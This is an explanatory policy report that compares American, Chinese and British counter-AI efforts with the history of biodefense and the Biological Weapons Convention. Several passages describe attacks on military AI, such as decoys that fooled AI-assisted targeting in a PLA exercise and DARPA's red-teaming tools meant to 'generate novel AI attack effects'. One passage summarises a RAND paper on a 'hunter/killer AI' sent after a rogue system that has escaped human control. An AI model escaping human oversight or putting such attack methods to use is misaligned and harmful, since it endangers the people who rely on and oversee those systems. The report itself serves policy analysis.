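# Defensive AI programs aimed at rival systems, and the lessons of biodefense

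## What are counter-AI programs, and why compare them with biodefense?

A counter-AI program is an effort to resist or defeat the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a rival uses or may build, or to find weaknesses in them. The United States and China are both doing such work. Their armed forces are adding AI to drones, surveillance and target selection, and planners on each side expect the other to try to fool those systems. American officials present much of the counter-AI work as defensive.

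Biodefense, the work of protecting people, animals or crops against biological weapons, has a much longer history than counter-AI programs, and the officials who ran it made the same claim for decades. Critics replied that some of the work created dangerous capabilities, kept them secret, and relied on guesses about enemies that mostly reflected the thinking of the people making them.

The official reasoning in the two fields can sound almost identical. Jonathan Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004) quotes Penrose Albright, then a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, as saying that the government wanted to "get ahead of the emerging threat" by thinking through the ways an enemy might genetically modify a pathogen. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a military program that attacks American AI systems to test them, told DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency,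 that enemies might combine several kinds of attack on AI and that "we certainly want to get in front of that issue". Similar wording is weak evidence that the programs are alike, and Albright was talking about germs that an enemy might make, while Bastian was talking about equipment that American soldiers will use. Whether the programs are alike depends on what they actually do, and people use "counter-AI" for several quite different things.

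### Four activities under one name

The term "counter-AI" can refer to defending AI systems or attacking them. Vergun's *Battle Looming Between AI and Counter-AI, Says Official* reported a Pentagon official's prediction of a contest between AI and counter-AI, but said little about what counter-AI would involve. *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, written for The Cipher Brief by a former leader of the CIA's digital work, uses the term for the race to protect AI from manipulation. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence site, argues that Australia's future lies in breaking its adversaries' AI rather than building the best or the most AI.

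The mildest activity is attacking one's own AI to find out where it fails. DARPA's *SABER* program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which Bastian manages, is a clear public example. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's inputs can manipulate its outputs. But they have mostly shown this in simulations or under controlled conditions, and DARPA considers the risk to systems on a real battlefield largely unknown. The agency wants a standing team to test self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years by attacking them.

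China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) writes openly about defeating a rival's military AI in the field, which it calls "counter-AI warfare". Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise in which one side planted decoy guns and false signs of troops. The other side's AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real targets, and that side revealed its own positions by firing on them. It had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. PLA writers divide an enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommend attacking all three at once.

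In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan (2026), a North Carolina congressman, proposed a classified research program on countermeasures against adversaries' military AI, along with a cell of analysts to look for weaknesses that American forces could exploit. The proposal is an amendment offered to a defense bill and does not create the program by itself. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects that cyber operators, electronic warfare units, special forces and conventional strike weapons may all take part in degrading AI-enabled forces, so much of this activity need not involve any AI on the attacker's side.

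Some people want to build AI to fight other AI. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, complained that policymakers treat AI too much as a threat to contain, and called for defensive systems that can fight back. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organization RAND, considered a "hunter/killer AI" that would track down and remove a system that had escaped human control. The hunter would need strong offensive abilities and enough independence to use them against a capable opponent, and Vermeer was unsure that such a system could also be kept under human control. An AI built to fight a rival state's systems would face the same difficulty.

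The most drastic activity is preparing to disable a rival's AI development before it succeeds. In these discussions, the rival's goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people can. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", an idea Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, in which a state that sought dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter as much as the truth. Fear that the other side is close to a decisive weapon could motivate an attack even if no such weapon is possible.

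RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China reaching AGI before any American firm. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity leaned toward action against China's AI progress, even though some of the options would strain stability between the two countries.

Some of these activities resemble biodefense much more closely than others. SABER is rather like testing a gas mask. Sabotaging a foreign AI project has no real counterpart in a vaccine laboratory. It is closer to the 1998 American missile strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials believed was linked to chemical weapons. Judging one activity therefore does little to settle how to judge the others.

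### The borrowed vocabulary

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. Vaccination is a simple example. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Gregory Koblentz, 2004) recounts that in December 2002, with war against Iraq approaching, the United States set out to vaccinate nearly a million soldiers, health officials and medical workers against smallpox. The purpose was protection, but a suspicious government could reason that an army immune to smallpox could spread it without its own soldiers catching it.

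Such suspicions are hard to dispel when knowledge or tools are dual use, meaning that they serve both protection and attack (or, more loosely, both peaceful and hostile ends). After the invasion of Iraq, the CIA judged that two trailers were mobile germ-weapon plants. Other experts, some of them inside the US government, disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons.

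Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks, plans or builds as the analyst would. Koblentz notes that some of the agents Iraq and the Soviet Union had turned into weapons surprised American experts. The experts may have expected both countries to choose the same agents as they would, but a lack of information would have produced the same surprise.

A red team is a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The name dates from the Cold War, when red stood for the Soviet Union and its allies. Tucker points out that red-teaming in biodefense ranged from writing scenarios at a desk to making and testing new pathogens. The laboratory work is a form of threat assessment, in which researchers make or test a weapon, or part of one, to learn what an enemy could do with it. In Project Clear Vision, for instance, a CIA contractor set out to rebuild and test a small Soviet-designed germ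 bomb.

### Tucker's argument

Tucker, a researcher at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, was writing when federal funding for civilian biodefense was growing rapidly. Spending was $414 million at the time of the 2001 attacks, and the Bush administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. The administration was also putting more emphasis on what it called science-based threat assessment. Government laboratories would study, and in some cases might create, the kinds of engineered pathogens that terrorists or hostile states could develop next, so that drugs and vaccines would be ready sooner.

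The real problem behind this was that defenders who wait to see a weapon before developing a defense start years behind. Most medical defenses work only against one particular agent, and Koblentz put the time needed to develop a new vaccine at eight to ten years, compared with two or three to turn a pathogen into a weapon.

Tucker thought the promised head start was largely an illusion, because nobody could predict well enough what to prepare for. The plans assumed terrorists had advanced biotechnology, but the public evidence on al Qaeda suggested crude efforts with familiar agents. States had more skill, but scientists trying to guess which of many possible pathogens a foreign laboratory would choose were prone to mirror-imaging. They would tend to build the weapon they would have built in the enemy's place, and then a defense against it.

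Even if the guess was wrong, the program would have produced a real pathogen and the knowledge of how to make it. Tucker worried less about burglars than about trusted insiders. At the time, more than 11,000 people had permission to work with dangerous agents, and one person could carry a culture out of a building in a small plastic vial. Background checks help, but the CIA and the FBI had both employed spies who passed them. If the pathogen or the knowledge got out, the program would have created the threat it was meant to anticipate.

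The difference between offensive and defensive biology lies largely in intent, which is hard to judge, so cautious states react to what their rivals are able to do. A government that learned of new American pathogens, or suspected that classified research had produced them, might start similar work to avoid falling behind. That work could begin as defense and gradually become offensive. Each side would then see the other's precautions as confirmation of its fears, a pattern Tucker called a vicious circle.

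Koblentz had already described this dilemma in biology in the winter 2003/04 issue of *International Security*, in an account that Tucker cites. It adapts an idea of the political scientist Robert Jervis but puts more of the blame on poor intelligence. Governments that cannot see into a rival's program plan for the worst. Because protective and hostile research look so similar, they may mistake a defensive program for an offensive one, and the defenses they build in response look threatening in turn. Koblentz saw a risk that biodefense programs aimed at terrorists would give other states a reason to start or keep weapons programs.

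Gerald Parker, who directed threat analysis at the Department of Homeland Security, responded that the department's new center would not enhance pathogens for "what-if" studies, and would consider such work only if validated information indicated that someone else had already done it. This policy addresses the complaint about prediction fairly well. Tucker replied that it would not reduce alarm abroad, because foreigners cannot check what prompted an experiment.

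Tucker's argument depends most on whether the research can predict threats, because a government might reasonably accept leaks and alarm if it could. Tucker asserts this part of the argument more than he documents it. He names mirror-imaging as an error but gives no case of a laboratory that prepared for the wrong germ. His claim about rivals is also a forecast, and he names no country that had begun a program because of American biodefense. Historical evidence could support or undermine both claims.

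### Three tests for AI

Most of this reasoning applies to any program that makes a dangerous thing in order to study it, keeps it secret, and chooses what to make by imagining an enemy. It yields three tests for counter-AI programs: capability creation, secrecy and mirror-imaging.

The evidence for applying them is much poorer than in biology, where, as Koblentz notes, declassified papers, defectors and investigations have revealed the history of national programs. Counter-AI programs are new and partly classified. Much of the public material consists of proposals, such as Harrigan's amendment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another proposal, calls for the United States to develop ways of countering adversaries' AI-enabled forces as part of getting safely through the transition to AGI. Much of the remaining material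 comes from press reports and from tests that AI companies run on their own models. Defense One draws heavily on PLA publications, and doctrine in an army newspaper is better evidence of what officers want than of what their units can do. Even DARPA's public description of SABER gives aims but no results. A lack of public evidence of a harmful program is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

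The charge of *capability creation* is that a program produces a new ability to do harm, which could escape or be put to another use. Supporting it would take evidence such as a working attack that succeeds against many systems, including civilian ones, or an AI model with new offensive skills that a thief could copy. It would count against the charge if a program only found and fixed faults peculiar to one vehicle, or repeated attacks that anyone could already read about. Defense One says that Chinese products for testing and protecting AI models also sharpen the skills needed to attack an opponent's models. That is plausible, but the article gives no example.

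*Secrecy.* Classification alone cannot decide this test, because every army keeps secrets. It would be damaging if officials had hidden whole programs from the legislators or agencies responsible for checking them, or if a rival had reacted to work it could only guess at. Published aims and budgets, regular reports to a legislature, and secrecy limited to technical detail would be favorable. Harrigan's amendment is mixed on this test. It would classify the countermeasures program but require the Pentagon to report every year to the armed services committees, with a classified annex on Chinese military AI and on priorities for countering it.

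*Mirror-imaging* is the hardest to establish, because it usually shows only once the rival's real program comes to light. Until then, a program can be judged by where it gets its picture of the enemy. The biodefense critique applies with some force if planners infer what China must be building from what American laboratories have built, or justify a project by a capability that nobody has observed. It applies much less if they work from captured equipment, observed exercises or the rival's own writings, and if they record their predictions and later check them. According to Defense One, the PLA's interest in deception reflects lessons from the war in Ukraine, which is a better basis than imagination. Harrigan's proposed cell would have to include people who know China's military modernization as well as people who know AI, which would be some protection against analysts who know only how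 their own side builds things.

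## What is publicly known about programs against rival AI?

The American record is the easiest to follow because much of it consists of dated official documents that name specific offices. DARPA is funding one research program, President Trump has signed an order with a classified annex, and the House of Representatives has approved a plan to look for weaknesses in China's military AI. Less is public about other countries' work, and more of it concerns protecting AI than defeating it.

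### SABER

DARPA invited bids for SABER on March 17, 2025, in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). It planned a single 24-month phase with four stages and gave researchers until May 6 to submit full proposals. Bastian, the program's manager, said nobody had a well-developed way to check AI-enabled equipment already in service for weaknesses an enemy could use.

In a series of realistic exercises, SABER's red teams are to attack vehicles and aircraft that other programs have developed. DARPA would evaluate the teams as well as the machines, and the teams would develop new tools as they went along. Bastian hopes the Pentagon will eventually make this kind of testing a normal part of buying, fielding and maintaining AI equipment.

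DARPA asked SABER bidders only for ways to choose, build and combine tools that "generate novel AI attack effects", not for repairs. That makes sense for a testing program, which needs attacks to run its tests. But a tool that defeats an American self-driving vehicle might also defeat a similar foreign one, so whether SABER serves its protective purpose depends on what the Pentagon does with the tools afterwards.

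The sums made public are small. In February 2026, DARPA announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems' electronics business in Merrimack, New Hampshire. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that DARPA might award more.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, is mostly about getting American forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but some of its instructions directly concern rivals. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum.

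Trump told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The order covers everything from chips and data to finished applications, as well as foreign governments' AI policies. The State Department is to work out how to share the findings with allies.

Other instructions concern American systems. The Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to form partnerships with willing AI companies through the AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles code-breaking and communications security. The partners might share intelligence on threats, vet employees or hold joint red-team exercises. White House officials and several agencies were also told to plan new computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI, if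 Congress provides the money.

The public text contains no instruction for an agency to attack a foreign AI system. Such an attack would naturally start with intelligence on a rival's chips and models, but that intelligence is also the best protection against mirror-imaging. Trump ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, or by early September. Any instructions about defeating foreign AI could be in that annex.

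### The House amendment

Harrigan's amendment of June 2026 addresses rival AI much more directly. It would rewrite the part of a fiscal year 2019 defense law that governs the Pentagon's central AI office to add an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". The initiative would study what AGI could mean for national security, analyze competition with China and other adversaries, and develop countermeasures against their AI-enabled military capabilities.

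The countermeasures program's name is slightly misleading, because none of its targets requires AGI. Harrigan defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in many fields, including weapons science, hacking, persuasion and improving itself. The program would target autonomous weapons, AI-directed cyber operations, AI-assisted intelligence gathering, and AI used in command and control, some of which armed forces already use. The Pentagon's AI office would run the program with DARPA and the department's head of research and engineering.

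A separate cell of analysts would track China and other designated adversaries. It would draw on classified reporting from the NSA, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and keep a classified database of Chinese military AI programs, their leaders and suppliers, and estimates of when they will succeed. It would also look for weaknesses in adversaries' AI "that could be exploited to maintain United States military advantage". Maintaining an advantage is a broader aim than protection, and a Chinese reader would have no reason to call it defensive.

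Yet the same analysts would have to propose ways to avoid or reduce the dangers of AI competition itself. They would also judge whether American export controls were slowing China's progress. The cell could therefore conclude that attacking Chinese AI was a bad idea, or that trade restrictions would do more.

War games would cover how advanced AI might cause a crisis or upset existing military plans, and how it might create "strategic opportunities" for the United States. The Pentagon would then write emergency plans, including how to work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. Within a year of the law's passage, it would have a plan for adding the initiative's findings to its campaign and contingency plans, so work that began as research could reach commanders quite soon.

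Much of the rest is protective. The Pentagon would prepare ways to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. It could borrow from the Energy Department's rules for nuclear secrets to keep the most dangerous systems from spreading. It would also have to assess whether to build AGI itself, in a centralized and highly secure project. That is only a study, but it shows how preparing for a rival's AI could lead the United States to start a program to build its own.

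Under the Harrigan text, at least half of the technical staff would need graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a closely related field, and staff could spend 90 days or more working at AI laboratories and companies. The text does not include a sum of money.

Part of the idea appeared in an August 2025 amendment, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), that would have had a Pentagon office review AI developers' plans for managing dangerous capabilities. Harrigan used nearly the same wording a year later.

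### Has it become law?

The House adopted Harrigan's amendment, but on the latest evidence it has not become law. *H.R. 8800*, a list of House floor business from the House Republican Cloakroom, a party office, includes it as Amendment No. 153. The list's one-sentence summary describes it as an instruction to track China's AI capabilities and prepare to counter adversaries' AI. That is consistent with the June text, but the summary is too short to show whether the wording changed before the amendment reached the floor.

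The House approved the amendment by voice vote in a bundle of more than fifty, with at most 40 minutes of debate for all of them. The same bundle covered LED lighting on naval vessels, a warship to be called the USS Phoenix, and treatment for babies with flattened heads. This is a normal way to handle a large defense bill, but it makes the vote poor evidence that members thought hard about a classified program to defeat Chinese AI.

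The House passed the whole bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). It also attached an unrelated bill on voter eligibility. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a separate version 18 to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed on July 14. On October 15, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's.

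Since the 1970s, Congress has enacted the annual defense bill an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1, so lateness is not a sign of failure. Harrigan's section remains a proposal because negotiators could drop or rewrite it before a final vote.

Even if it passes, it will need money from a separate appropriations bill, because the annual defense bill sets policy and authorizes spending but doesn't supply the funds. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting the committee's vote in mid-November.

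The House adopted some related amendments in the same way. In one, Vern Buchanan of Florida asks the Pentagon for a report on AI-powered attacks against American bases and personnel, and on adversaries' use of AI for surveillance and targeting. Another, from Austin Scott of Georgia, would have the Pentagon identify and disrupt the supply chains of rival powers' defense industries. The summary of Scott's amendment does not mention AI, but such a program could extend to chips used in AI-enabled weapons.

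An amendment from Foushee, another North Carolina member, would have the Pentagon review the catastrophic risks of its own advanced AI. It was not in the bundle with Harrigan's proposal.

### Who is in charge?

Publicly known American counter-AI work is split among several agencies. DARPA runs SABER, the NSA's center helps protect American models, and the director of national intelligence is responsible for finding out what foreign AI can do. If Harrigan's amendment became law, much of the remaining work would go to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

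The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Cameron Stanley, who leads the office, said its programs and partnerships would continue without interruption. Vincent also reported that the office's website now gives the public less information about who runs them. Harrigan's text assigns the new duties to the head of the old office or to any successor official the defense secretary names, so the new title should not prevent the duties from being carried out.

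The office's main job is to supply AI to American forces. It is responsible for the Maven Smart System, software built by Palantir that helps commanders follow a battle and combine intelligence from many sources. Under Harrigan's plan, the same office would also develop ways to defeat the Chinese equivalents. One benefit is that people who know where their own systems fail can make good guesses about where similar systems will. The plan also risks mirror-imaging, because the staff could easily base their picture of a Chinese command system on Maven.

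On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the government's personnel director, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, and is supposed to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organizations, among others.

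The group's membership would be unusual for a weapons program, and Trump's announcement did not mention countering foreign AI. The connection is its leader, Clayton, whose regular job includes the intelligence collection on foreign AI that Trump ordered in June. He could use that intelligence in decisions about domestic AI policy. It is unknown whether the group will have any say over counter-AI work.

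The armed services are also doing some of this work themselves. On April 27, 2026, the Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis used AI to attack Army networks continuously, changing its methods faster than human defenders could respond.

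The Army wanted defensive AI agents, programs that can carry out a series of steps with little human direction. It asked for existing tools and hoped to begin trials of promising ones within 30 to 90 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The agents would fight other AI on the Army's own networks, which is much milder than sending an agent into someone else's. The enemy in the exercise was hypothetical, and in its account, the Army does not explain what evidence about real adversaries went into the scenario.

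### Outside the United States

China's work is harder to describe as a set of programs. The PLA's writings on counter-AI warfare, and the exercise in which decoys misled AI-assisted targeting, are good evidence that Chinese officers take the subject seriously. But they do not reveal a budget, a responsible office or a list of equipment, which are the details that make it possible to assess SABER. Harrigan's proposed database is partly meant to fill that gap, though its contents would be secret.

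Chinese researchers can more easily read about American policy. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) explained the June memorandum less than three weeks after Trump signed it, along with an executive order on testing advanced AI that he had signed three days before the memorandum. A university commentary is not a statement of Chinese policy, but it is safe to assume that the PLA can read the same documents, including a bill that openly refers to exploiting weaknesses in Chinese AI.

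Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024, with an initial £8.22 million of government money. The laboratory brings together the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, defense scientists and universities to study how hostile states might use AI against Britain and how to protect British AI systems. Its stated purpose is close to SABER's, with more emphasis on civilian cybersecurity. The government did not present the laboratory as a way to defeat foreign systems, though research on how attackers defeat AI could also inform British attacks.

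NATO is further from having a program of its own. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024, partly to protect members against hostile uses of AI. The strategy is a shared policy, and members would carry out most of the practical work. Russia's defense ministry announced a department for AI in 2022, but described its task as using AI in new weapons. The announcement gives little indication of whether Russia is also preparing to defeat other countries' AI.

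### Sorting the programs

The table places each effort under the closest of the four counter-AI activities. "Funded" means a government has announced money for the work, and "reported" means the evidence is military writing or press coverage.

| Effort | Closest activity | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| SABER (US) | Testing one's own AI | Funded: $3.9 million contract announced |
| AI test range (US) | Testing one's own AI | Planning ordered; depends on money from Congress |
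| Laboratory for AI Security Research (UK) | Testing and protecting one's own AI | Funded: initial £8.22 million |
| Countermeasures program and analytical cell (US) | Defeating a rival's military AI in the field | Proposed: adopted by the House only |
| PLA counter-AI warfare (China) | Defeating a rival's military AI in the field | Reported |
| Army cyber defense trials (US) | Using AI to fight AI | Planned after an April 2026 exercise |
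| Disruption of rivals' defense supply chains (US) | Possibly disabling AI development, though AI is not named | Proposed: adopted by the House only |
| Intelligence on foreign AI (US) | Could support any of the four | Ordered by the president |

All the announced funding is for testing and protecting a country's own systems. Efforts aimed at someone else's AI are either proposals or known only from press reports. Sabotage of a foreign AI project as a form of deterrence appears only in think-tank papers and exercises.

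This pattern may make the real work look milder than it is. Governments have reason to advertise that they test their own vehicles, since contractors have to know what to bid for and soldiers have to trust the equipment. But if a government announced a weakness in a rival's targeting software, the rival would fix it. More aggressive programs are less likely to have a public budget line, so the American and British records are better evidence of what the two governments are willing to defend in public than of everything they are doing.

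## What separates lawful biodefense from banned weapons work?

No treaty defines what counts as defensive work against a rival's AI. Biology has had a legal definition since 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), opened for signature in 1972, came into force. That definition works well for stockpiled bombs but badly for laboratory work, which has been the subject of most arguments about biodefense.

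### The two halves of Article I

BWC members promise in Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological weapons. The article covers germs and toxins in one paragraph and the equipment for delivering them in another, and the two paragraphs are worded differently.

The paragraph on germs and toxins is a purpose-based ban, under which members may hold an agent only if its type and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine maker or an army testing detectors may therefore keep anthrax bacteria, but a government that plans to spray the bacteria on a city may not.

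Tucker notes that new technology is less likely to make a ban worded this way obsolete, but the ban doesn't specify which pathogens a country may keep for threat assessment, or how much of each. Milton Leitenberg reports in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that the Pentagon told the Washington Post in 2002 that it had no quantitative limits for the agents it held, though the amounts were "generally small".

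Article I, paragraph 2 of the Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" or in war, with no exception for protection. Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (2006), argues that "designed" refers to how the object is engineered, regardless of how its owner intends to use it. A rifle used to stir paint is still a rifle. On this reading, a government could not lawfully keep a germ bomb even in a state museum.

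James Leonard, who led the American side in the original negotiations, also took the strict view. He explained that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defense, because a country could then have built all the parts of a weapon and called them protection. The legal scholars whose argument Tucker summarizes made a similar case and added that nobody could then judge whether a country was complying.

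When the CIA planned to test its copy of a Soviet germ bomb, government lawyers argued that the tests were lawful as long as the United States had no offensive purpose. Colleagues replied that a weapon is by definition meant to do harm. The treaty's text gave the lawyers some support, since a copy built only to measure how it scatters a harmless substitute is arguably not for "hostile purposes". So did American criminal law, which bans biological weapons but exempts delivery systems for protective or other peaceful purposes. Enemark thinks that exemption may have persuaded officials that the project was legitimate, but a national law cannot weaken a country's treaty obligations. The colleagues' stricter reading also fits the treaty better, because the negotiators wrote an exception for peaceful purposes into one paragraph and left it out of the next, which covers weapons.

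The disagreement determines what an outside inspector has to find out. On the strict reading, an inspector who finds a germ bomb needs only to understand how it works, while one who finds a flask of bacteria also has to know why somebody grew them. If the permissive reading is right, the inspector also has to know why somebody built the bomb, and a government can answer any accusation with an assurance about its motives.

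### How research stayed outside the treaty

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research, although Britain had proposed banning research aimed at producing biological weapons in August 1968. Britain also wanted civilian health authorities to have access to any work that might arouse suspicion, and wanted such research to be open to international investigation and to as much public scrutiny as national security and trade secrets would permit.

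A full British draft followed in July 1969. Hansard's *Chemical and biological warfare* records that Mulley, the minister responsible, told Parliament the draft would ban producing and possessing biological agents as well as using them. It also required members not to "conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents and equipment.

The final text omitted that clause. It came directly from a Soviet redraft of March 1971, according to a British government answer in Hansard (1971), the record of parliamentary proceedings. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the superpowers' agreement to August 5 of that year, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Leitenberg attributes the omission of research to American and Soviet diplomats but does not explain it. Britain seems to have focused on other provisions. Its government told Parliament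 that the main differences between the British and Soviet drafts were a ban on use and a procedure for complaints about use.

The clause would have had a limited effect, because someone would still have had to establish whether research was "aimed at production". The access Britain proposed in 1968 would probably have helped more, because outsiders could have gone and asked.

Without the clause, a lot depends on what "develop" means. Members may not develop a banned agent, but governments have never agreed where research stops and development starts.

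On November 25, 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons and publicly restricted American work to research on "defensive measures", according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The same day, Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, issued a looser, top-secret directive, now public as the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). It confined the program to defensive purposes such as immunization, but added that this "does not preclude research into those offensive aspects" of biological agents that defenders needed to understand.

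Officials had tried to be more precise. In late October a National Security Council review group asked for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive work, and it received a revised study on November 10. The study conceded that even a purely defensive program would need some offensive research. It expected a defensive program to focus on basic and exploratory science, warning devices and medical treatment, and an offensive one to emphasize mass production and turning agents into weapons. This is a reasonable account of the difference, but Kissinger put none of it in the directive. By January 2002 a Pentagon press statement was claiming that the United States had ended "all offensive biological research" in 1969, which is not what Nixon had ordered.

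The next attempt at guidance came in 1975. BWC members had until December 26 that year to destroy their banned agents and weapons or convert them to peaceful use, and American agencies needed to know what they could keep. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention* (1975), Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll pointed out that the treaty allowed peaceful purposes without defining them. He sent the White House an agreed list of permitted activities but left agencies to judge the types and quantities of germs "on a case-by-case basis".

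Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, issued the guidance in a memorandum three days before the deadline. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, a journal on chemical and biological weapons, printed it in full alongside its editorial *Preventing the Hostile Use of Biotechnology* (2002). The memorandum lists seven permitted purposes, and most are uncontroversial, such as treating disease, improving agriculture and teaching. The important one is protection against biological agents, which covers masks, filters and detectors as well as "vulnerability studies".

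Scowcroft did not define "vulnerability study," which could mean a desk exercise on whether hospitals would cope with an attack or an experiment with a live germ. Tucker stresses that the memorandum did not authorize new pathogens or new ways to turn them into weapons. Since agencies could keep biological agents only for the listed purposes, the omission suggests such work was not allowed. The *Bulletin*'s editors wrote that parts of the later secret American program clearly went beyond the 1975 limits. Still, an official who wanted to make a new pathogen could fairly easily have described the work as a vulnerability study or vaccine research.

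The checks on the heads of departments that held germs were weak. In a 1975 note to President Ford, *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, Scowcroft explained that the State Department's legal office was responsible for interpreting the treaty. But the department heads would certify that their own departments' work complied, and their certification would be enough.

### The problem of intent

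Leitenberg, who had worked in a laboratory, asked in 1970 at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute whether anything about a piece of research showed that it was military or civilian, offensive or defensive. He concluded that it was perhaps possible to tell, but that people's answers depended largely on what they knew or suspected about the whole national program. He called this the program's "intent", and the term caught on.

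He later wrote that this conclusion was circular, which greatly reduced its value. Suppose an analyst studies a country's experiments to find out whether it is developing weapons. If the experiments would look the same either way, the analyst has to rely on an existing opinion of the country. The experiments then seem to confirm that opinion, although they provide no evidence for it.

In a study of American biodefense, Charles Piller and Keith Yamamoto collected summaries of 329 biotechnology projects that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out the 86 that looked most offensive. They thought 23 of these could have helped someone make agents that defeat vaccines. But as Leitenberg observes, any biodefense manager would answer that defenders have to know whether their own vaccines can fail. He repeatedly asked Piller and Yamamoto how they had classified the projects and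 never got a full explanation. Suspicious readers of a defensive program would be expected to get these results, but so would accurate readers of a weapons program with good cover stories.

In June 2001 a campaign group called the Sunshine Project mistakenly accused the German military's medical laboratories of crossing into offensive work, partly because they had a bacterium carrying genes for antibiotic resistance. The strain had come from a Swedish defense laboratory with those genes already in it. Scientists had added them as markers, a routine research tool, not to make the germ resist treatment. The group later accepted that the German armed forces had no aggressive intention, though it still wanted them to destroy the bacteria.

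Leitenberg examines a harder case involving genetically modified viruses. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, which carried out part of the Soviet weapons program, charged that scientists at VECTOR, a Siberian virology institute, had made such viruses as a step toward a weapon. VECTOR's officials admitted making one but said they wanted a better vaccine.

This answer was believable. In the 1980s Joel Dalrymple, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, used a closely related technique to look for vaccines. He traveled to Siberia to give a talk on the work, which scientists from VECTOR attended. British defense researchers also used genetic engineering to develop vaccines. Civilian scientists were using the technique in cancer research and gene therapy, often with no military connection. Another Soviet weapons project used nearly the same method that medical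 researchers use to study multiple sclerosis in animals.

Leitenberg had no doubt that the Soviet program was offensive and enormous, but he did not think anyone could settle the dispute over VECTOR from the two sides' accounts alone. When asked how he knew, Alibek said he had been deputy director when his colleagues devised the experiments, and that the vaccine was their cover story. His evidence was about the people and the program, and no one could have found it in a description of the experiments.

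Alibek's answer also suggests that the circular reasoning is avoidable. People normally use other knowledge to interpret an experiment, and this becomes circular only when that knowledge is really just mistrust or comes from the experiments themselves. A former insider or an investigator with official records has a separate source of knowledge, though defectors are often wrong. The problem is worst for people who have little more than a list of projects, which is roughly the position of a Chinese analyst reading DARPA's public description of SABER. Whether the analyst believes that SABER's new attacks are for testing American vehicles will probably depend on what they already think of the Pentagon.

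Offensive and defensive biology look very similar in early research but diverge later, as Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the Army's biodefense laboratory, told a Senate committee in 1989. Vaccine developers try to weaken or kill a germ, while weapon developers try to make it more dangerous and need far more of it. In Huxsoll's view, research to make germs more harmful, more stable or easier to spread violated the BWC.

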